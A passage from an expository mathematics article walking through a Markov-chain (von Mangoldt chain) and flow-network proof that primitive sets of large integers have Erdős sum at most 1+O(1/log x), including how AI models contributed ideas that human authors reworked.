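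But this calculation averages over all integers of a given size, while a primitive set may consist entirely of unusual ones, so the proof needs the balance at each n separately.

### Mertens' theorem

The inflow to a particular n is a sum over q, so we need to know how the values Λ(q)/q are distributed. Mertens' theorem for Λ, which appeared in the last section as a by-product of the von Mangoldt identity, gives their running total:

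sum of Λ(q)/q over all q ≤ t = log t + O(1).

At t = 10, for example, the sum is 1.695 and log 10 is 2.303, a difference of −0.608.

*Explicit estimates*, from the Prime Number Theorem And project to formalize results about primes, shows that the O(1) term always lies between −2 and log 4 + 4 (about 5.39). The lower bound comes from comparing the sum of log n over n ≤ t with the integral of the logarithm. The upper bound comes from a version of Chebyshev's estimate, ψ(t) ≤ (log 4 + 4)t, which controls the rounding errors.

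### Estimating the inflow

The function Λ is zero at most integers and large at primes, but its running totals grow smoothly. Partial summation, the version of integration by parts for sums, lets us work with only those totals.

Write A(t) for the sum of Λ(q)/q over all q ≤ t, and let g(t) = 1/log²(nt). Then n times the inflow is the sum of (Λ(q)/q) g(q). Since g decreases to 0, we can recover its value at q by adding up all its later decreases:

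g(q) = ∫ −g′(t) dt, with t running from q to infinity.

Multiply this by Λ(q)/q and add over all q. A given t lies in the range of integration for exactly those q that are at most t, and their coefficients add up to A(t). Hence

n × inflow = ∫ A(t)(−g′(t)) dt, with t running from 1 to infinity.

Mertens' theorem now lets us replace A(t) by log t plus an error of at most 5.39 in size.

We integrate the log t part by parts. The boundary terms vanish because log t is 0 at t = 1 and (log t)/log²(nt) tends to 0 as t grows. This leaves the integral of g(t)/t = 1/(t log²(nt)). Substituting v = log(nt) turns it into the integral of 1/v² from log n to infinity, which is 1/log n.

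The error part is at most 5.39 times the integral of −g′(t). That integral is the total decrease of g from t = 1 onward, so it equals g(1) = 1/log² n. Dividing everything by n gives

inflow to n = 1/(n log n) + O(1/(n log² n)).

At n = 10^100, these constants place the inflow between 99.1% and 102.4% of the weight.

The estimate applies to every n, whatever its prime factors, because the inflow formula depends on the factorization of q but only on the size of n. For example, the chain goes straight to 1 from the prime 1021, while from 1024 = 2^10 it has ten equally likely next steps. Yet the inflow to each number is about 92.4% of its weight. If the weight depends only on the size of n, so does the inflow, and one commenter on Bloom's website calls this lack of dependence on the arithmetic of n the key feature of the von Mangoldt approach.

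We can also count only the mass that arrives from far above n. Starting the calculation at some y ≥ 2 instead of at 1 gives

sum of Λ(q)/(q log²(nq)) over all q ≥ y = 1/log(ny) + O(1/log²(ny)).

With y = n, the right-hand side is about 1/(2 log n), so roughly half of the inflow to a large n comes from numbers above n², which have more than 200 digits when n = 10^100. For the same n, division by a q of at most 10 contributes less than 1% of the inflow.

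### The inflow never exceeds the weight

The error in Mertens' theorem may be positive or negative, so the theorem doesn't determine whether the inflow is slightly above or below the weight. Alexeev and colleagues prove that the inflow is below the weight for every n ≥ 2, with no error term.

Their first step is to remove the squared logarithm. For any a > 1,

1/log² a = ∫ u a^(−u) du, with u running from 0 to infinity,

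as one can check by writing a^(−u) as e^(−u log a) and integrating by parts. Apply this with a = nq and exchange the sum with the integral, which is allowed because every term is nonnegative. Then

n × inflow = ∫ u n^(−u) F(u) du, where F(u) = sum of Λ(q)/q^(1+u) over all q.

The formula in the last section gives F(u) = −ζ′(1+u)/ζ(1+u). The number n now appears only in the factor n^(−u), so one bound on F works for all n. If F(u) ≤ 1/u, the integral is at most the integral of n^(−u), which is 1/log n, so the inflow is at most 1/(n log n).

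Alexeev and colleagues prove the stronger bound

F(u) ≤ log 2/(2^u − 1) for every u > 0.

It implies F(u) ≤ 1/u, because 2^u lies above its tangent line at 0, which gives 2^u − 1 ≥ u log 2.

The right-hand side of the stronger bound expands as the geometric series log 2 × (2^(−u) + 4^(−u) + 8^(−u) + ...). This is what F(u) would be if we replaced the values Λ(q)/q at the prime powers q with a value of log 2 at each of 2, 4, 8 and so on. The running totals of the new values grow like log t, as those of the original values do. This replacement makes the inflow easy to calculate, and the bound guarantees that the result is no smaller than the true inflow.

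Let r = log n/log 2, so that n = 2^r. The replacement gives

inflow/weight ≤ r/(r+1)² + r/(r+2)² + r/(r+3)² + ...

Since r/(r+t)² decreases as t grows, the sum is less than its integral over all t > 0, which is exactly 1.

For n = 2 we have r = 1, and the sum is 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... = π²/6 − 1 ≈ 0.645. The inflow to 2 is therefore at most about 0.645 times the weight of 2. Numerically, the actual inflow is about 0.553 times that weight. Since the weight is 0.7213, the inflow is about 0.40 and the outflow is about 0.72.

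| n | Inflow divided by weight | Upper bound from powers of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.553 | 0.645 |
| 6 | 0.760 | 0.831 |
| 1,000 | 0.923 | 0.952 |
| 10^6 | 0.960 | 0.975 |
| 10^100 | 0.9975 | 0.9985 |

For large n the true ratio is close to 1 − γ/log n, where γ is Euler's constant, because F(u) is close to 1/u − γ when u is small and the factor n^(−u) makes the contribution of larger u negligible. Alzer and Kwong (2021), in *Some inequalities for the Riemann zeta function*, proved a bound that accounts for the γ/log n term, F(u) < 1/u − γ/(1+u) for every u > 0, which refines an inequality that Delange published in 1987. This bound also shows that the inflow stays below the weight. At n = 10^100 it gives an upper bound of 0.9975 on the ratio, which matches the true value to four decimal places, but at n = 2 it gives 0.726, which is weaker than 0.645.

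The conjecture about large numbers needs only a ratio of at most 1. The extra room at small n matters for another result, that the primes have the largest Erdős sum of any primitive set. Alexeev and colleagues say that people, not the model, suggested the bound on F and the resulting inequality for the inflow while working on that result with GPT-5.4 Pro.

### The eta function

The bound on F is equivalent to a statement about the Dirichlet eta function, which is the zeta function with alternating signs:

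η(s) = 1 − 1/2^s + 1/3^s − 1/4^s + ...

Changing the signs of the even terms subtracts each of them twice. The even terms of ζ(s) add up to 2^(−s) ζ(s), so η(s) = (1 − 2^(1−s)) ζ(s). Now take logarithms, differentiate, and put s = 1 + u. The first factor contributes log 2/(2^u − 1) and the second contributes ζ′/ζ, which gives

η′(1+u)/η(1+u) = log 2/(2^u − 1) − F(u).

Since η is positive, the bound on F holds for every u > 0 exactly when η never decreases for s > 1.

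Numerically, the function η appears to increase with s. It equals log 2 ≈ 0.693 at s = 1, about 0.822 at s = 2 and about 0.902 at s = 3. The series alone does not make this obvious. As s grows, the subtracted term 1/2^s shrinks, which raises the sum, but the added term 1/3^s also shrinks, which lowers it.

Alexeev and colleagues follow one of several previously published proofs. In it, Adell and Lekuona write η(s) as the average of an increasing function of a random variable. For s > 0, let X_s be a gamma random variable, which has probability density x^(s−1) e^(−x)/Γ(s) for x > 0, where the gamma function Γ(s) makes the total probability 1. When s is a whole number, X_s is the sum of s independent waiting times, each exponentially distributed with mean 1.

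The average of e^(−mX_s) is (m+1)^(−s), because multiplying the density by e^(−mx) only changes e^(−x) to e^(−(m+1)x), and rescaling x gives the factor. For m = 0, 1, 2 and so on, these averages are the terms of the eta series without their signs. Inside the average, the alternating series is geometric:

1 − e^(−X_s) + e^(−2X_s) − ... = 1/(1 + e^(−X_s)).

So η(s) is the average of h(X_s), where h(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). *Riccati-Gamma Dynamics for Concavity and Asymptotics of Generalized Dirichlet Eta Functions* (Covei, 2026) uses the dominated convergence theorem to justify exchanging the series with the average. The theorem applies because the partial sums of the geometric series never exceed 2 in absolute value.

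The function h rises from 1/2 at x = 0 toward 1. If t > s, then X_t has the same distribution as X_s + Y, where Y is an independent gamma variable with parameter t − s. For whole numbers this just means waiting for t − s more events. Since Y is positive, h(X_s + Y) is always greater than h(X_s), and taking averages gives η(t) > η(s). This proves the bound on F, and with it the inequality for the inflow. (Covei writes that the results of Alexeev and colleagues also rely on the concavity of η, but their argument uses only the fact that η does not decrease.)

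### What the two estimates are for

The proof has to give every n ≥ x a hitting mass of 1/(n log n). Hitting mass is starting mass plus inflow, so the starting mass at n must be the weight minus the inflow. The inequality ensures that this difference is never negative.

The proof would still work with a small excess of inflow. Excesses of order 1/(n log² n) at every n ≥ x add up to only O(1/log x), whereas excesses of a fixed 1% would have an infinite sum, because the weights 1/(n log n) do. A commenter on Bloom's website sketches a version of the proof that uses only Mertens' theorem.

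The estimate from Mertens' theorem determines the constant in the final bound. All the starting mass lies at or above x and eventually moves below x, so the amount that crosses x is the total starting mass. By the estimate with y = x/n, a mass of about 1/(n log x) lands on each n < x when it crosses. The sum of 1/n over these n is about log x, so the total starting mass is close to 1.

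## The proof from start to finish

The theorem is that if every member of a primitive set A is at least x, where x ≥ 2, then f(A) ≤ 1 + O(1/log x). To prove it, we choose starting masses for the von Mangoldt chain so that every integer n ≥ x has a hitting mass equal to its weight, ν(n) = 1/(n log n), and then add up the starting masses. The chain steps from nq to n with probability P(nq → n) = Λ(q)/log(nq). The six steps below follow the version that Alexeev and colleagues published in May 2026, which reworks the argument GPT-5.4 Pro found.

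### Step 1: cut off the set at X

We may assume that A has no members above some number X, as long as we prove the bound 1 + C/log x with the same C for every X. For any primitive set A, the members up to X also form a primitive set, so the sum of their terms in f(A) is at most 1 + C/log x. All the terms are positive, so these sums converge to f(A) as X grows, and f(A) is also at most 1 + C/log x.

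The choice of starting masses depends on the cutoff. Step 2 gives each n a starting mass equal to its weight minus its inflow. Without a cutoff, this difference is only about γ/(n log² n), and the differences for all n above 10^100 add up to about 0.0025. That is too small to bound the Erdős sum of the products of 333 primes, which is almost 1. Nearly all the mass at each number would come from its multiples, and their mass would come from their own multiples, without ever having a starting point.

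### Step 2: choose the starting masses

For every n from x to X, let

b(n) = ν(n) − sum of ν(nq) P(nq → n) over all q from 2 to X/n,

and let b(n) = 0 for all other n. The sum is the mass that n would receive from its multiples up to X if each of them had a hitting mass equal to its weight. The starting mass b(n) makes up the rest.

We need b(n) ≥ 0 because a starting mass cannot be negative. This follows from the inequality in the last section, since all the multiples of n together supply at most ν(n) and only some of them contribute here.

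For x = 4 and X = 12, the masses are as follows.

| n | Weight ν(n) | Inflow from multiples up to 12 | Starting mass b(n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1803 | 0.0349 (from 8 and 12) | 0.1455 |
| 5 | 0.1243 | 0.0131 (from 10) | 0.1112 |
| 6 | 0.0930 | 0.0094 (from 12) | 0.0837 |
| 7 | 0.0734 | 0 | 0.0734 |
| 8 | 0.0601 | 0 | 0.0601 |
| 9 | 0.0506 | 0 | 0.0506 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0 | 0.0434 |
| 11 | 0.0379 | 0 | 0.0379 |
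| 12 | 0.0335 | 0 | 0.0335 |
| Total | 0.6966 | 0.0573 | 0.6393 |

Numbers above X/2 have no multiples in the range except themselves, so they start with their full weight.

### Step 3: check the hitting masses

With these starting masses, h(n) = ν(n) for every n from x to X. The proof is by induction from the top down.

No mass starts above X and the process never moves upward, so h(n) = 0 for n > X. Now take an n in the range and suppose that the claim holds for every larger number in the range. The formula for the hitting mass is

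h(n) = b(n) + sum of h(nq) P(nq → n) over all q ≥ 2.

The terms with nq > X are zero. In the others, h(nq) = ν(nq) by assumption, so they add up to the sum subtracted from ν(n) in Step 2. Adding b(n) gives h(n) = ν(n).

In the example, 12 has hitting mass 0.0335, all of which starts there. Of this mass, 0.0094 moves to 6, where another 0.0837 starts. The total equals the weight of 6, which is 0.0930 (up to rounding).

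This step relies on the cutoff to start the induction and on the Markov property to get the formula for h(n). It gives no control over the hitting masses of numbers below x, but the proof doesn't need any because every member of A is at least x.

### Step 4: use primitivity

Since A is primitive, each portion of the starting mass passes through it at most once, so the hitting masses of its members add up to at most the total starting mass. By Step 3 the hitting mass of a is 1/(a log a), so

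f(A) ≤ sum of b(n) over all n from x to X.

The proof uses primitivity only here. Steps 2 and 3 don't involve A, and the starting masses are the same for every primitive set in the range. If the longest divisibility chain in A had k members, each portion of mass could pass through A up to k times, and the final bound would be k times as large.

In the example, the bound is 0.6393. Among primitive sets of numbers from 4 to 12, {4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 11} has the largest Erdős sum, 0.5595.

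### Step 5: count the mass that crosses x

Each portion of the starting mass moves from a number at least x to a number below x exactly once, so adding up the mass moved in these steps gives the total starting mass.

The formulas agree. By the definition of b, the total starting mass is the sum of ν(r) over all r from x to X, minus the mass of every step that both starts and ends in this range. By the von Mangoldt identity, the probabilities of the steps from r add up to 1, so we can split ν(r) into the masses ν(r)Λ(q)/log r of the separate steps from r to r/q. The subtraction removes every step with r/q ≥ x. What remains is

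total starting mass = sum of Λ(q)/(r log² r) over all r from x to X and all divisors q of r with r/q < x.

In the example, all the mass at 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 11 goes below 4 on the next step. So does two thirds of the mass at 8, since one of the three equally likely steps from 8 leads to 4. The next step goes below 4 with probability 0.699 from 10 and 0.279 from 12. The total mass that goes below 4 is 0.6393, the same as in the table.

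### Step 6: add up the crossings

Now sort the crossings by the number n = r/q at which they land. We can also drop the condition r ≤ X, since this only adds positive terms. Then

f(A) ≤ sum over all n < x of (1/n) × [sum of Λ(q)/(q log²(nq)) over all q ≥ 2 with nq ≥ x].

The estimate from Mertens' theorem in the last section, with y = x/n, shows that the sum in brackets is 1/log x + O(1/log² x). For n above x/2, x/n is less than 2, so we use y = 2 instead. Then ny = 2n is at least x, so the same upper bound holds.

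The sum of 1/n over all n < x is log x + O(1). Hence

f(A) ≤ (log x + O(1)) × (1/log x + O(1/log² x)) = 1 + O(1/log x),

which completes the proof. None of the error terms depends on X or on A, so Step 1 extends the bound to primitive sets with no largest member.

The constant is 1 because the two logarithms cancel. The sums of 1/n and Λ(q)/q up to x both grow like log x with coefficient 1, and the second sum gives the 1/log x in the other factor.

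### Where the error γ/log x comes from

Let C(x) be the total mass of the crossings with no upper limit on r. Steps 1 to 5 show that f(A) ≤ C(x) for every primitive set A whose elements are all at least x. This bound has no error term, and only Step 6 introduces one.

For x = 2, we can calculate C(x) directly. A crossing must land on 1, and the von Mangoldt chain can step to 1 only from a prime or a power of a prime. A prime p contributes its full weight, 1/(p log p), and the primes together contribute 1.6366. The power p^k has weight 1/(k p^k log p) and steps to 1 with probability 1/k, so it contributes 1/(k² p^k log p). For k ≥ 2 these contributions add up to about 0.161. Every primitive set of numbers above 1 therefore has an Erdős sum of at most about 1.798. This proves Erdős's 1935 theorem that one constant bounds all these sums, and it gives an explicit value for the constant. The bound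 exceeds the true maximum, 1.6366, by exactly the mass that steps to 1 from higher prime powers without visiting a prime.

For larger x, compare C(x) with C(X) for some X > x. Suppose every integer n has mass ν(n) and sends it all down one step. Each n from x up to X receives its inflow and sends out ν(n), so it adds the difference

s(n) = ν(n) − inflow to n

to the mass moving down. A step from X or above to a number below x belongs to both C(X) and C(x), so it does not affect their difference. Therefore

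C(x) = C(X) + sum of s(n) over all n with x ≤ n < X.

As X grows, C(X) tends to 1, because the estimates in Step 6 hold in both directions. This gives

C(x) = 1 + sum of s(n) over all n ≥ x.

The last section found that the inflow to a large n is close to 1 − γ/log n times its weight, so s(n) is close to γ/(n log² n). Since the sum of 1/(n log² n) over all n ≥ x is close to 1/log x, we get

f(A) ≤ 1 + γ/log x + O(1/log² x).

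This is the sharper bound that Sothanaphan found with GPT. For numbers with at least d digits, where d is large, it is about 1 + 1/(4d).

The formula for C(x) separates the 1 from the error. With a cutoff at X, each n lacks the inflow that would have come from above X. This missing inflow is about 1/(n log X) and makes up most of n's starting mass. It is spread evenly over the number of digits. For X = 10^10,000, for example, about as much starts at numbers with 1,000 to 2,000 digits as at numbers with 8,000 to 9,000. With this X and x = 10^100, the total is about 0.99, and it tends to 1 as X grows. The rest of the starting mass covers the differences s(n) and becomes the γ/log x term.

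Since s(n) is always positive, C(x) is greater than 1 for every x, so even an exact evaluation of the crossings could not remove the γ/log x term. A smaller error would require changing the chain or a closer analysis of the mass that misses A. In their May 2026 paper, Alexeev and colleagues suggest that proving a much smaller error may require assuming further conjectures, such as the Riemann hypothesis.

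### The same proof as a flow network

We can also prove the theorem without any random process. Think of the integers as joined by pipes, with a pipe from nq to n that carries a flow of

Λ(q)/(nq log²(nq)).

This is the mass that the von Mangoldt chain moves from nq to n if nq has mass ν(nq). The outflow from each n > 1 is exactly 1/(n log n) by the von Mangoldt identity, and the inflow is 1/(n log n) + O(1/(n log² n)) by Mertens' theorem. The inflow and outflow at each point are therefore nearly equal.

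Given a primitive set A of numbers from x to X, let Ω be the set of all numbers that are at least x and divide a member of A. For example, if A = {12} and x = 4, then Ω is {4, 6, 12}. When we add up inflow minus outflow over the members of Ω, each pipe between two members cancels, because it counts once as inflow and once as outflow. The total is therefore the flow that enters Ω from outside minus the flow that leaves it. This difference is at most the sum of O(1/(n log² n)) over all n ≥ x, which is O(1/log x).

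Primitivity gives a lower bound on the flow into Ω. If a member a of A received flow from another member of Ω, say aq with q > 1, then aq would divide some b in A. That would make a a proper divisor of b, which is impossible in a primitive set. All the inflow to the members of A therefore comes from outside Ω, and it is at least f(A) − O(1/log x).

Flow leaves Ω through pipes from n in Ω to n/q outside it. Since n divides a member of A, so does n/q, which means n/q can be outside Ω only if it is less than x. The flow that leaves Ω is therefore at most C(x), the total of all the crossings, which is 1 + O(1/log x) by Step 6. Comparing the two flows gives f(A) ≤ 1 + O(1/log x).

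This version doesn't need starting masses, induction, or the inequality that the inflow never exceeds the weight. But Ω depends on A, whereas the same starting masses from Step 2 work for every primitive set in the range.

In his blog post on the paper by Alexeev and colleagues, Tao writes that the flow arguments often reduce to the discrete divergence theorem, which says that the net flow out of a region equals the total flow added at its points. These arguments give very short proofs of many of the paper's results. The paper still mainly uses Markov chains, which Tao considers natural and potentially more flexible for further applications.

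### The cut-capacity inequality

The flow argument works for other chains, other weights and other regions. Take any downward Markov chain on a set of positive integers, a sub-invariant weight ν for it, and any set S of numbers at which the process does not stop. Then every primitive set A satisfies

sum of ν(a) over all a in both A and S ≤ sum over all n in S of ν(n) × (probability that the next step from n leaves S).

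Alexeev and colleagues call this a cut-capacity inequality. In a flow network, a cut divides the points into two parts, and its capacity is the most that can flow from one part to the other. Here the cut separates S from everything else, and the right-hand side is the cut's capacity.

The paper leaves this short proof to the reader. We can assume only finitely many members of A are in S, since the general case follows by taking larger and larger finite subsets. Let Ω be the set of all numbers in S that divide one of these members.

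- The members of Ω send out a total flow equal to the sum of their weights.
- As before, no flow from inside Ω reaches a member of A. Every other n in Ω receives at most ν(n), because ν is sub-invariant. The flow that stays inside Ω is therefore at most the total weight of the members of Ω that are not in A.
- The rest of the flow leaves Ω, and it is at least the total weight of the members of A in S.
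- Every step that leaves Ω leads to a divisor of a member of A. That divisor would be in Ω if it were in S, so the step also leaves S.

The flow out of Ω is thus at most the right-hand side of the inequality, which proves it.

For the von Mangoldt chain with ν(n) = 1/(n log n) and S the set of integers n ≥ x, the right-hand side is C(x). The inequality therefore replaces Steps 1 to 5, leaving only the calculation in Step 6.

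Lubell's argument is another special case. For the random division of 30, let ν be the hitting probability and let S be the set of divisors greater than 1. The process can leave S only from 2, 3 or 5, each of which has weight 1/3, and from there it always steps to 1. The right-hand side is then 1, and we recover the bound for primitive sets of divisors of 30.

This inequality came from ChatGPT, which Alexeev and colleagues were using to check the paper and propose further results. They turned five of its suggestions into remarks in the paper and discarded several others.

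### Sets of numbers with restricted factors

Another of these five remarks improves the constant when the members of A come from a restricted set of integers. A set D is divisor-closed if it contains every divisor of each of its members. Examples include the set of odd numbers and the set of numbers whose prime factors all belong to a given list.

If A lies in a divisor-closed set D, so does every number in Ω, and the flow that leaves Ω can land only on members of D. In Step 6 we then need to add up 1/n only over those n below x that are in D. Alexeev and colleagues obtain the bound

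f(A) ≤ (1 + O(1/log x)) × (sum of 1/n over all n ≤ x in D)/log x.

For odd numbers, the sum of 1/n is about half of log x, so the bound tends to 1/2 as x grows. This constant is the best possible, because the products of exactly k odd primes have Erdős sums that tend to 1/2 as k grows. More generally, if no member of A shares a prime factor with a fixed number m, the bound tends to the proportion of integers that share no prime factor with m. For m = 30, this is 8/30, or about 0.267.

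The multiples of a fixed number d > 1 are not divisor-closed, but dividing every member of a primitive set of such multiples by d gives another primitive set. Since ν(dn) ≤ ν(n)/d, the limiting bound is 1/d. For even numbers this is again 1/2, so the bounds for odd and even numbers add to 1.

A commenter on Bloom's website wanted to extend these bounds to numbers divisible by an exact power of a given prime, and asked whether the lack of divisor-closure was an obstacle. It doesn't prevent us from proving an upper bound, because we can divide out the fixed power first. For example, if every member of A is twice an odd number, halving the members gives a primitive set of odd numbers. The limiting bound for A is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

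### What the human authors changed

The von Mangoldt chain came from the model. In his blog post on the paper by Alexeev and colleagues, Tao calls the switch to this chain the key innovation and says that it came from the AI-assisted proofs, "though not quite in the notation and framework presented here". The paper says that its authors produced and reviewed the final proofs, using the AI-generated ones as starting points where appropriate.

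Some evidence about the original argument comes from a later exchange on Bloom's website. A commenter asked GPT-5.4 Pro to explain how it had reached its solution and posted a summary of the answers by another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. The summary lists several checks that the successful approach had passed:

- the step probabilities add up to 1
- the process moves along a divisibility chain and so meets a primitive set at most once
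- the different possible last steps before reaching a number exclude one another
- a recurrence relates each number to its predecessors in the process
- the total starting mass is manageable

These match the main ingredients of Steps 2 to 6. If the summary is accurate, the model's argument already had the logical structure of the published proof. The summary is weak evidence, though, because it is a model's after-the-fact account of its own work.

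In the same discussion, Tao remarked that AI-generated proofs, including this one, tend to dwell on the routine parts of an argument and not stress the most original ones. The published version has a different emphasis. Alexeev and colleagues define the von Mangoldt chain and sub-invariant weights before the proof begins and put the estimates for Λ in a separate lemma. The proof then takes little more than a page.

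## An exactly preserved weight, and why similar rules fall short

The weight ν(n) = 1/(n log n) loses a little at each step of the von Mangoldt chain, and these losses cause the error γ/log x in the main proof. A slightly smaller weight loses nothing and leads to a second proof, which starts all its mass at the number 1.

### The exact weight

Tao conjectured that an exactly invariant weight exists, and George Lowther proved it. Will Sawin and Kevin Barreto then found a formula independently of each other, according to Alexeev and colleagues:

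ν_Λ(n) = ∫ log n/(ζ(s) n^s) ds for n > 1, with s running from 1 to infinity,

and ν_Λ(1) = 1. To check that it is invariant for n > 1, we calculate the inflow to n when every integer has this weight:

inflow to n = sum of ν_Λ(nq) Λ(q)/log(nq) over all q ≥ 2

= ∫ (1/(ζ(s) n^s)) × [sum of Λ(q)/q^s over all q] ds

= ∫ −ζ′(s)/(ζ(s)² n^s) ds

= ∫ log n/(ζ(s) n^s) ds = ν_Λ(n).

In the second line, the factor log(nq) in the weight cancels the log(nq) in the step probability. The third line uses the fact that the sum of Λ(q)/q^s over q is −ζ′(s)/ζ(s). Since −ζ′/ζ² is the derivative of 1/ζ, the fourth line is an integration by parts. Its boundary terms vanish because 1/ζ(s) is 0 at s = 1 and n^(−s) tends to 0 as s grows.

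For n = 1, the third line is the integral of the derivative of 1/ζ(s). Since 1/ζ(s) rises from 0 to 1, the inflow to 1 is exactly 1.

The same calculation shows why ζ has to appear. If we replace 1/ζ(s) with an unknown function G(s) satisfying G(1) = 0, the inflow becomes the integral of −G(s)ζ′(s)/ζ(s) against n^(−s), and the weight becomes the integral of G′(s) against n^(−s). These are equal for every n if G′/G = −ζ′/ζ, which makes G a constant multiple of 1/ζ. The familiar weight 1/(n log n) corresponds to G(s) = s − 1, the leading term of 1/ζ(s) near s = 1.

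### How close the two weights are

More precisely, 1/ζ(s) = (s − 1) − γ(s − 1)² + O((s − 1)³) near s = 1. Only values of s within about 1/log n of 1 matter much when n is large, because n^(−s) falls so quickly. Integrating term by term gives

ν_Λ(n) = (1/(n log n)) × (1 − 2γ/log n + O(1/log² n)).

The 2 comes from the integral of u² n^(−u) over u > 0, which is 2/log³ n.

| n | ν_Λ(n) divided by 1/(n log n) | 1 − 2γ/log n |
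|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.397 | −0.665 |
| 6 | 0.622 | 0.356 |
| 1,000 | 0.860 | 0.833 |
| 10^6 | 0.924 | 0.916 |
| 10^100 | 0.99502 | 0.99499 |

The exact weight is always the smaller of the two, since ζ(s) > 1/(s − 1) for every s > 1.

We can also reach ν_Λ without knowing its formula. According to a comment on Bloom's website, Tao originally suggested applying the downward step to 1/(n log n) repeatedly and taking the limit. At n = 2, one application lowers the weight from 0.721 to 0.399, and the limit is 0.286. The process converges quickly because the difference between 1/(n log n) and ν_Λ is at most a constant times 1/(n log² n), and each step at least halves a weight of that form.

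### Running the chain upward

Suppose each n has mass ν_Λ(n). One downward step moves a mass of ν_Λ(nq)Λ(q)/log(nq) from nq to n. If we send the same amounts in the opposite direction, the share of the mass at n that goes to nq is

P(n → nq) = (ν_Λ(nq)/ν_Λ(n)) × Λ(q)/log(nq).

These shares add up to 1 because the inflow to n is exactly ν_Λ(n), so they define a Markov chain that multiplies at every step. Alexeev and colleagues call it the adjoint of the downward chain. With the weight 1/(n log n), the shares would add up to less than 1, and we would need an extra state, ∞, to absorb the rest.

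Now start the upward chain at 1. It hits every n with probability exactly ν_Λ(n). This is true at n = 1. For a larger n, suppose it holds for all the smaller divisors of n. The chain can arrive at n only from n/q for some q that divides n, so

h(n) = sum of ν_Λ(n/q) × (ν_Λ(n)/ν_Λ(n/q)) × Λ(q)/log n over all q > 1 that divide n.

The factors ν_Λ(n/q) cancel. What remains is ν_Λ(n) times the sum of Λ(q)/log n, and that sum is 1 by the von Mangoldt identity.

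For example, the chain goes from 1 to 2 with probability 0.286, from 1 to 4 with probability 0.051, and from 2 to 4 with probability 0.177. It therefore hits 4 with probability 0.051 + 0.286 × 0.177 = 0.101, which is ν_Λ(4). Half of this probability comes from the path through 2 and half from the direct step from 1, just as the downward chain from 4 is equally likely to go to 2 or to 1.

### The second proof

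The numbers visited by the upward chain form a divisibility chain, so it meets a primitive set at most once. Hence, for every primitive set A,

sum of ν_Λ(a) over all a in A ≤ 1.

There is no error term and no condition on the size of the members. For the primes, the sum is about 0.90, because about a tenth of the time the first step from 1 goes to a higher prime power such as 4, 8 or 9, and every later number is then composite.

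If every member of A is at least x, the expansion of ν_Λ shows that 1/(a log a) is at most 1 + 2γ/log x + O(1/log² x) times ν_Λ(a). Adding over A gives

f(A) ≤ 1 + 2γ/log x + O(1/log² x),

which proves the conjecture again. Alexeev and colleagues record this argument as a remark. It needs no cutoff at X, and the total starting mass is 1 by construction, so there are no crossings to add up. It doesn't use Mertens' theorem either. All it needs to know about the primes is how ζ(s) behaves near s = 1.

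The drawback is a larger constant in the error term. The main proof can be made to give an error term of γ/log x, which is half as large. At x = 10^100, the error term is 0.0025 in the main proof and 0.0050 here.

The second proof loses this factor of 2 only in its last step, which treats every member of A as if it were close to x. If A contained only numbers close to x, the chain would usually jump over all of them. Let T be the first number at or above x that the upward chain visits. When x is large, log T exceeds c log x with probability about 1/c for any c ≥ 1. For example, if x = 10^100, T has more than 200 digits about half the time. The average of 1/log T is about 1/(2 log x).

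If the chain meets A, it does so at T or later. The correction 2γ/log a at the member it meets is therefore at most 2γ/log T, whose average is γ/log x. If we instead average the exact ratio of the two weights at T, we get C(x), the total mass of the crossings in the main proof. The two proofs therefore give the same bound when we carry out the last step of the second carefully.

Neither error term is likely to be the true one. For primitive sets of odd numbers, the limiting bound is 1/2 and some error is necessary. Padhi proved that the products of exactly k odd primes have an Erdős sum of 1/2 + β 2^(−k), up to a smaller term, where β is about 0.16. The smallest of these products is x = 3^k, so the sum exceeds 1/2 by about β/x^0.63, which is far smaller than any constant times 1/log x.

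### Removing one prime at a time

The von Mangoldt chain sometimes divides by 4 or 9 and so jumps over a primitive set. Tao asked on Bloom's website what would happen with a rule that only ever removes a single prime. Let v_p(n) be the number of times p divides n. The sum of v_p(n) log p over the primes p dividing n is log n, so we can move from n to n/p with probability

v_p(n) log p/log n.

In the stick picture, this rule also picks a random point, but it divides by the prime p whichever of the pieces for p the point falls on. From 12, it divides by 3 with probability 0.442, as before, and by 2 with probability 0.558, whereas the von Mangoldt chain splits that 0.558 equally between dividing by 2 and by 4. The two rules are identical at squarefree numbers (those with no repeated prime factor), which make up about 61% of all integers, and they differ only slightly at most other large numbers.

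Tao hoped that the invariant weight of this rule would have an equally clean formula and would reduce the error term, perhaps to something much smaller than 1/log x. Barreto found a formula:

ν_P(n) = a(n) log n × ∫ n^(−s) e^(−P(s)) ds, with s running from 1 to infinity.

Here P(s) is the sum of p^(−s) over all primes, and a(n) is the product of 1/v_p(n)! over the primes dividing n. For example, 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, so a(360) = 1/(3! × 2! × 1!) = 1/12.

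The proof of invariance is almost the same as before. The step from np to n has probability v_p(np) log p/log(np). The factorials cancel the new factor v_p(np), since v_p(np) a(np) = a(n). After log(np) cancels, the sum over p of (log p)/p^s is −P′(s), and −P′(s)e^(−P(s)) is the derivative of e^(−P(s)). The same integration by parts then completes the proof.

Unlike ν_Λ, this weight has a sum of exactly 1 over the products of exactly k primes, for every k, because a chain that removes one prime at a time cannot skip a layer. Tao suggested that this identity might offer another route to the precise formula of Gorodetsky, Lichtman and Wong for the Erdős sums of these layers, if one could compensate for the factor a(n).

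But that factor also makes the second proof fail. When n is large, ν_P(n) is about 1.371 a(n)/(n log n). This is 37% larger than 1/(n log n) at squarefree numbers, but 31% smaller at numbers of the form 4m with m odd and squarefree. At multiples of 2^10 it is smaller by a factor of more than two million. The sum of ν_P over a primitive set is still at most 1, but this gives only a very weak bound on the Erdős sum of a set whose members are all divisible by 2^10.

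Tao also asked about restricting the von Mangoldt chain to squarefree numbers, which is possible because every divisor of a squarefree number is squarefree. Barreto's formula for this case replaces 1/ζ(s) with the product of 1 − p^(−s) over the primes that do *not* divide n. The resulting weight, ν_sf, is roughly 1/(n log n) times the product of p/(p − 1) over the primes dividing n. It is about 3.75/(n log n) if n is a multiple of 30 with no other small prime factors, and close to 1/(n log n) if all the prime factors of n are large.

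Even for squarefree numbers, the original von Mangoldt chain gives a better bound than either variant. For primitive sets of large squarefree numbers, the chain's result for divisor-closed sets gives a limiting bound of 6/π² ≈ 0.608, while ν_sf gives 1 and ν_P gives 0.729.

### Whether the choice was lucky

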